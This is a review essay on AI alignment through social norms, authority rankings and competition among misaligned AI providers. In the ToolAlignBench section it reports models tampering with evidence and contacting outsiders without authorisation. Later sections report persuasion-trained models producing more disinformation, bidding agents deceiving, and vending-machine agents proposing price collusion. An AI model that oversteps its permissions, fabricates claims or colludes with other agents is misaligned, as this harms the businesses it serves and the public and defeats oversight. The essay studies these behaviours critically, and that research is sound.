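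The review also describes a game in which twelve copies of one model decide how much to give each other. When the copies could spend resources to punish each other, copies of Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while copies of Gemini punished too much and lost resources. In other work, language-model agents developed metanorms. Results differed between runs of the same model, and models may recognise a famous game from their training data, so these experiments are weak evidence about how agents would behave once deployed.

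### The use of silly rules

People also enforce rules that seem to benefit nobody. Awá men, who are hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers.

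Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, even if the rule matters a lot to the group. They argue that silly rules help people see whether their group still enforces its important rules.

The simulations used groups of 100 agents. Each interaction has a potential victim and a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. When an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If a share θ of the agents are punishers, the victim's average gain is 2θ − 1, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only when θ is above one-half. The agents don't know θ and estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules create extra interactions in which the victim has nothing at stake but everyone still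 learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

In the first simulation, 60 per cent of agents were punishers, and the agents were as confident of this as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules only did harm here, because punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they will punish. With nine silly interactions for every important one, a loss of 0.02 each time adds up to 0.2 per important interaction. An agent is the victim half the time, so it expects to gain only 0.1 in return.

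The second simulation made the agents less certain, as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. They still estimated θ, the share of punishers, at 60 per cent, but meeting one non-punisher would cut that estimate to 40, compared with 59 for the confident agents. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of the groups with nine silly interactions per important one survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In a third simulation, only 40 per cent of agents were punishers, so agents were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

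These simulations fix who punishes from the start. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) instead trained agents that had to learn both to punish and to comply. The agents collect berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and after 100 steps the poison reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry was responsible. Agents can also give up 20 points to fire a beam that takes 35 from whoever it hits.

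In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and hitting it with the beam earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other runs added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents in these runs learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. The extra taboo helped because it gave them more chances to learn how to punish. The 2022 version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise found that pointless rules can help agents learn to follow norms in general.

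The experiment doesn't explain why anyone punishes at a loss to themselves, because the game rewards them for punishing. But it suggests that an AI system should not dismiss a rule just because it looks pointless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the system should still identify which rules are silly, so it can drop those first when following every rule becomes too burdensome.

### A newcomer who copies everything

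*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a group's rules by watching and taking part. Two agents running GPT-5-nano discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B. They shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if it followed a secret rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules that the models were unlikely to have seen as norms in training.

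A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. It did much better when a separate component edited its messages to fit the group's rules, although performance varied widely by type of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more it copied the habits. In one case, the rule required a single symbol, but the newcomer inferred that every message needed that symbol, another symbol and two particular words.

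Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside. To test whether the models would do the same, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most models did much worse on both the questions and the rule. Both scores fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the model that was best at inferring rules.

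Many of the norms that matter in an office are unwritten, such as how bluntly a junior employee may contradict a client. This limits how much an office can help its AI assistant by telling it the rules. An assistant that can't distinguish a norm from a colleague's habit will get these unwritten norms wrong, and a list of general principles won't help it much.

### Living together without agreeing

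In 2024, Leibo and colleagues proposed a theory of appropriateness that makes norms the main subject of alignment. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A *sanction* is anything that expresses approval or disapproval. A norm exists when, by convention, people in general approve of a behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. What is appropriate depends on the setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a customer-service one.

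In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI policy. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on one ethics. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Each patch keeps its own values, and courts, legislatures, manners and habits of compromise hold the patches together. People who dislike a judge's decision may still obey it because they accept the procedure, fear the police or have always obeyed judges.

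They recommend four things:

- AI systems should know more about their setting. A developer that can't tell a library from a casino has to make its model bland enough for the library.
- Communities should be able to adjust the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

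The first recommendation requires a good deal of personal data, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it would need strong privacy protection.

Their argument works well against "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It is weaker against voting and bargaining models, which already assume that people disagree. They also do not assume that people will converge on any kind of question, including factual ones, although they concede that better information can settle some disputes. But the answer to a factual question, such as whether a boiler is about to fail, does not depend on its owners' customs.

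The patches also overlap. The tenant and his neighbour may come from communities with different ideas about noise, but one lives directly above the other. Someone has to set the limits within which each community can adjust its AI systems. People will disagree about those limits too, so the problem of combining preferences returns at that level. It may be easier to solve there, because countries already have legislatures and courts for such disputes.

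### Richer values and better institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need a better account of values, and that the institutions around them need aligning too. A system that does exactly what its company wants can still do harm if the company wants the wrong thing. For example, a person may use a social network because they want meaningful connection, but the recommendation software records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue.

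Edelman and colleagues also object that a preference is only evidence of what somebody cares about, and that principles such as "be helpful" give too little guidance. They instead propose *thick models of value*, which specify what counts as a value, how values relate to one another and what makes one an improvement on another, without deciding which values people should hold.

In one example, people discussed with a language model how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, for example that the Bible forbids abortion. When asked what they would pay attention to in advising her, they mentioned values such as having a chance to talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judged which of these values was wiser in her situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans,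 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is good evidence that people can accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the winning values were wiser. The interview also filters out what its designers regard as slogans. Someone who believes abortion is wrong may consider that belief their value and the mentor a side issue.

One institutional proposal is an intermediary that represents thousands of users and pays AI companies according to how much their products help those users flourish. This would improve on paying for clicks if flourishing were easy to measure. If it isn't, companies would work on whichever parts of flourishing the intermediary could measure. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

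### Whose instructions come first

AI developers already use a simpler institution, a ranking of authority. OpenAI's chain of command, for example, puts the company's own rules first, then its business customers' instructions, then those of users. Anthropic's constitution generally gives Anthropic the most trust, followed by business customers and then users, but this order is not strict. A business can restrict what the model does for users, but may not turn the model against them.

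A ranking settles conflicts between instructions without comparing anybody's utilities. It helps much less in situations that no instruction covers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution contrasts rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", with judgement, which can adapt.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) studied such a gap in *ToolAlignBench*. They asked models to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. The models could also send emails and export, alter or delete files. The test has 128 invented cases from 16 fields. In half of them the documents reveal serious wrongdoing, such as distributing expired medicine, and in the other half they are innocent. Twelve models, most of them small, each went through every case five times. The table shows how often five of the models took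 each kind of action across all 128 cases.

| Model | Unauthorised action of any kind | Contacted outsiders | Alerted someone inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 27.5% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.4% | 26.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 47.3% | 6.3% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 47.7% | 14.4% | 35.3% |

Keluskar and colleagues attribute GPT-5-mini's low figures to training that puts system-level instructions above all others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They argue that companies need to be able to predict what their agents will do, whichever values the agents put first. GPT-5-mini was predictable, but it almost never alerted anyone inside the company either, except perhaps through the log. A human clerk who found evidence of expired medicine would probably see telling the compliance officer as an implied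 term of the job.

When the documents revealed wrongdoing, models tampered with evidence in 32.2 per cent of runs and contacted outsiders in 13 per cent. They also took unauthorised actions in 19.1 per cent of runs with innocent documents. These results don't show that the other models simply put the public before their employer, since deleting a report hardly protects the public. The employer's wishes were also not very clear, because the prompt let the models decide when and how to use their tools.

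Safety training seems to explain some of the whistleblowing. Keluskar and colleagues also tested versions of four models with their safety training largely removed. In the cases with wrongdoing, contact with outsiders fell from 43.4 to 6.9 per cent for Gemma and from 27.5 to 0.3 per cent for Mistral, but rose slightly for Llama.

### Bad norms and slow institutions

The expectation of punishment that keeps a block of flats quiet can also sustain an unjust rule. Suppose landlords in a town refuse tenants of a certain religion. A landlord who would gain 3 by accepting them will still refuse if he expects to lose more than 3 when his neighbours punish him. The norm can survive even if every landlord privately dislikes it. Leibo and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour.

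AI systems could make such norms harder to change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot that learns norms from old texts, such as children's stories, may keep obsolete ones alive. Easier enforcement could also entrench norms. If the penalty is 10 and people punish four violations in ten, a landlord who values breaking the rule at 5 will break it, because he expects to lose only 4. If software detects and reports every violation, he expects to lose 10 and complies. Norms often change because some people break them and get away with it, so perfect enforcement would remove one of the main ways to reform them.

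Defenders of norms have several replies. Levine and colleagues would let a system fall back on contractualist reasoning when a rule no longer serves the people it affects. Edelman and colleagues want models to record the reasons behind norms, so that the abolition of slavery counts as progress and not just a change of taste. Leibo and colleagues rely on continual feedback. This seems the weakest reply in the case of the landlords, since the people with the most power to punish are often those the norm suits. It would be safer to let AI systems point out that a norm conflicts with the law or with a community's other commitments, but leave people to decide whether to change it.

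Institutions can also be too slow. Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. They imagine an AI system that obtains permits for a large building project before the people the project will displace can organise. They propose AI representatives that negotiate for constituents in real time, using knowledge of their values. But constituents would have to trust these representatives to infer their views on questions they had never been asked, too quickly for a human to check. For a building project, it would be simpler to require a notice period long enough for residents to object themselves. That would give up some of the speed that makes the system attractive, and it would work only if the developer could not build somewhere without such a rule.

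## Can competition among misaligned AI systems serve users well?

Competition might protect users where institutions are too slow, since a customer can switch chatbots in a minute but a legislature can take years to regulate one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do almost as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system, as long as the systems are misaligned in different enough directions. In their model, several AI providers try to influence one user, which reverses the common agency setup of several principals paying one agent.

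### How the model works

1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its system replies at every point in a conversation. In practice, it does this by training and releasing a model.
2. The user finds out how the systems behave, questions them and acts.
3. Everyone receives a utility that depends on her action and on the state of the world. She cannot see that state, but the systems have information about it.

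The model extends *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of how an informed party can influence a rational one by choosing what to reveal. Providers care about what the user does but gain nothing just from being consulted.

The *convex hull* of the providers' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The main condition is that one of these averages comes within ε of the user's own utility for every action *a* and state *y*:

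|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The constant *c* can take any value, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences. The weights must exist, but nobody needs to know what they are.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and 60 per cent of patients do better on drug A. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 5. The systems can identify the right drug for each patient, but the doctor can't. Without help she prescribes A to everyone, for an average benefit of 8.

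Company A's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 20 if the doctor prescribes drug A. Company B's utility is the patient's benefit, minus 20 if the doctor prescribes drug A, because B has lost a sale. The biases must apply to only one drug, because a company that added 20 for every prescription would act exactly like an aligned one. With equal weights the two biases cancel, so the average of the companies' utilities equals the patient's benefit and ε is zero.

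| What the doctor learns | Patients given A | Patient's benefit | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8 | 28 | −12 |
| Slanted advice from B | 20% | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Everything | 60% | 10 | 22 | −2 |

If both systems reveal nothing, company B gains by informing the doctor. It gains even more if its system slants the advice, recommending B for everyone who needs it and for two-thirds of those who don't. Half of these recommendations are right, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. But company A can then raise its utility from 12 to 22 by telling her everything.

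The same reasoning proves the general result. The average of the companies' utilities always equals the patient's benefit. Whenever the benefit is below 10, full information would raise that average, so it would raise at least one company's utility. That company would gain by changing its system, so the situation is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose both companies earn 20 from every prescription of A. Every weighted average of their utilities contains the full 20, so none of them removes the bias. Each company gets 28 if the doctor learns nothing and 22 if she learns everything, so neither has a reason to inform her.

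Collina and colleagues argue that real drug companies' biases cancel because each drug has a single maker. The biases cancel only if the doctor has to prescribe something. If each of *k* companies adds a bias of *b* toward its own drug, an equal mix of the companies adds *b/k* to every drug and nothing to sending the patient home without one. This shared bias toward prescribing shrinks as more companies compete, but it would not shrink if every company gained from any prescription.

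### Three kinds of user

The convex hull condition supports three results, each of which holds in every equilibrium:

| What the user does | Further assumption | Her utility is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every system and makes the best use of the answers | An aligned system could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the systems know | What an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |
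| Reports her honest estimates, then picks better-looking actions more often but not always | Her information and the systems' are substitutes, so each adds less once she has the other | The best possible, minus 2ε and two further errors |
| Tries every system, then uses only the best one | None | What an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |

The second result has two further errors, one from the randomness of her choices and one from the limited length of the conversation. The error from limited length can be very large. With two possible actions and a 1 per cent chance that the conversation fails, the proof requires about 600 trillion rounds to reduce the error in her estimates to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and the error may be much smaller in real conversations.

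The third result is the most useful, because many people and companies settle on one provider after a trial. A provider that offers the user a better conversation wins her business, and the outcome is the same whichever provider makes the offer. However, she has to judge correctly how well each system would serve her. That is easier for a programmer, who can run the code a system writes, than for a doctor, who may never learn how a patient would have done on a different drug.

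The providers also have to take account of one another. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's utilities add up exactly to the judge's. But if each argues as though alone, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already leans towards conviction, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look innocent. The judge hears both but averages 1.67 instead of 2.

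### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of systems can match a user better than any single system does. They had the language model GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated these ratings as the user's utility. They then reworded the prompt to create up to 100 imperfectly aligned systems. With all 100, the best weighted mix had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single system.

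For films, the user's utility was the average human rating. The best mix reduced the error by about 71 per cent, or 75 per cent if the weights did not have to sum to 1. The plain average did worse than the best single system, so it matters that the theory allows unequal weights. Systems with more varied starting points, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres, gave similar results.

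In the third test, Collina and colleagues compared nine language models' answers to four opinion polls with those of 50 people per poll. The best mix of the models' answers, using weights that could add up to any total, was consistently closer to a person's answers than the best single model's answers were.

This is encouraging, but rewording one prompt for one model scatters errors around a shared target, and rival companies may not share a target. The tests also measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error on any outcome that matters. A mix could match a doctor's priorities on most patients and still be badly wrong about the few whose lives depend on the choice of drug.

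Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers, in which each system sends one message and the user has no information of her own. Her utility was never below the theoretical minimum and was usually above it. Adding a second provider usually raised her utility significantly. In the film data, they let providers take turns improving their offers, and about a quarter of the markets ended up better for the user than the worst equilibrium. The simulated providers and users behaved as the theory assumes, so these results show how cautious the guarantee is, but not whether real companies would behave this way.

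### Users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, extends the model to many users. Each user gets a guarantee like the earlier one if providers can treat users differently and a similar condition holds for each user. The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer a single system to all users.

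Suppose there are two providers and two users, Ana and Ben. The first provider gets 1 point if Ana learns the truth and 2 points if Ben gives up for lack of information. The second gets 1 point if Ben learns the truth and 2 points if Ana gives up. If each provider must offer both users the same system, informing one user informs both, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing and collect 2 points. If they can personalise, the first informs Ana and the second informs Ben. Both users benefit, but each provider gets only 1 point.

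New arrivals can also harm existing users. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything, which gives her a utility of 1. Then a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. If the provider cannot personalise its answers, it stops informing either user, and the first user's utility falls to two-thirds. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantees no matter who joins.

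### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that competition can make models behave worse. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

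The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of contests. A separate model checked all the messages for problems:

| Messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
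| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the facts. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29 per cent. "Disinformation" here means any number not in the source material, such as a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78.

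El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation again rose, by 18 per cent on average, and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that training to win increases exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases every kind of harm.

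The models' persuasiveness extended to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56 per cent of 925 choices between sales pitches.

### Why the two results differ

El and Zou's models learned only to be chosen. If two sellers each get a utility of 1 when the customer buys from them and 0 otherwise, their equally weighted average is one-half regardless of which product the customer buys or how good it is. Unequal weights only favour one seller. No weighted average tracks what is good for the customer, so the convex hull condition fails. The two drug companies satisfied it because they also cared about patients.

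But selfish providers don't always withhold information from users. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which rivals with exactly opposed aims reveal everything, provided, among other conditions, that the user's best action is different in every state. Users' ability to check advice may therefore matter more than providers' aims. The user in the theory knows how each system behaves and discounts its advice accordingly. El and Zou's simulated customers saw two pitches and had nothing to check them against, so they couldn't know that one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone.

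A competitor also could not point out the fabrication, because each model learned from contests between its own drafts. Competition reaches an equilibrium only when no rival can gain by changing its system to expose another. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who have outside knowledge, might penalise fabrication.

Deception does not always help an AI system win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language-model agents bidding for work deceived by default. Explicitly permitting GPT-5 to deceive raised the deception score of its bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its chances of winning.

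Competition probably works best where users soon find out whether advice was good, as they do when they run code. Voters and people seeking emotional support get less of this feedback, so they are closer to El and Zou's audience. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, did well when users compared it with the previous version.

### People outside the market

Even perfect competition would serve only the user. Suppose the tenant asks several assistants how best to frighten his neighbour. Most of the providers care about the neighbour too, but one cares only about what the tenant wants. Giving that provider all the weight satisfies the convex hull condition exactly. If the tenant tries every assistant and keeps the best, the third result guarantees him advice as good as an assistant with no concern for the neighbour would give. The other providers' concern, which counts as misalignment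 in the theory, therefore does not protect the neighbour.

El and Zou observe that the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation usually falls on the public rather than the company, unless a court holds the company responsible. Some providers impose limits. OpenAI's service refused to train a model on El and Zou's election task, but it accepted their sales and social media tasks. Anyone can train an open-weight model on all three, so the public still depends on laws and norms that apply to every provider.

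### Collusion and shared mistakes

The proof assumes that each provider acts alone. Suppose a third company also earns 20 from each prescription of drug A. The condition still holds, with weights of a quarter for each company that profits from A and a half for company B. Acting alone, company B would gain 10 by informing a doctor who knew nothing. But the other two would lose 6 each, so if we treat points as money, they could together pay company B 11 to keep quiet. A single company on the other side would lose only 6, which is less than the 10 it would have to pay.

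According to *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. That comparison is useful only if the AI providers compete, and AI agents sometimes propose not to compete.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 20 simulated years in which language models ran rival vending machines. The models were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. About a fifth of these involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join several others in charging $2.50 for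 snacks and $3.00 for water.

Agents that propose collusion may not manage to sustain it, and Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that collusion between AI agents weakens when the agents differ, as they usually do in practice. But the odds that an agent would email a competitor to propose collusion were 1.65 times as high if that competitor had recently sent it such an email. This pattern could help a cartel form, although the study does not show that one email caused the next.

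Providers can also fail in the same way without any agreement. Collina and colleagues show that the condition is likely to hold if each provider tries to match the user's utility and makes independent random errors, because these errors average out. Even then, their formula requires about 250 providers for 95 per cent confidence that ε is 0.1 or less, with two actions, two states and utilities between 0 and 1.

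The errors of real AI systems are unlikely to be independent, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. If every company rewards its models for pleasing users, every model may learn to flatter, and adding more models will not cancel the flattery. Collina and colleagues ask how one could audit a market to see whether it meets their condition. Ranking systems from best to worst would miss this problem, so an audit should also look for mistakes that all the systems make in the same direction.
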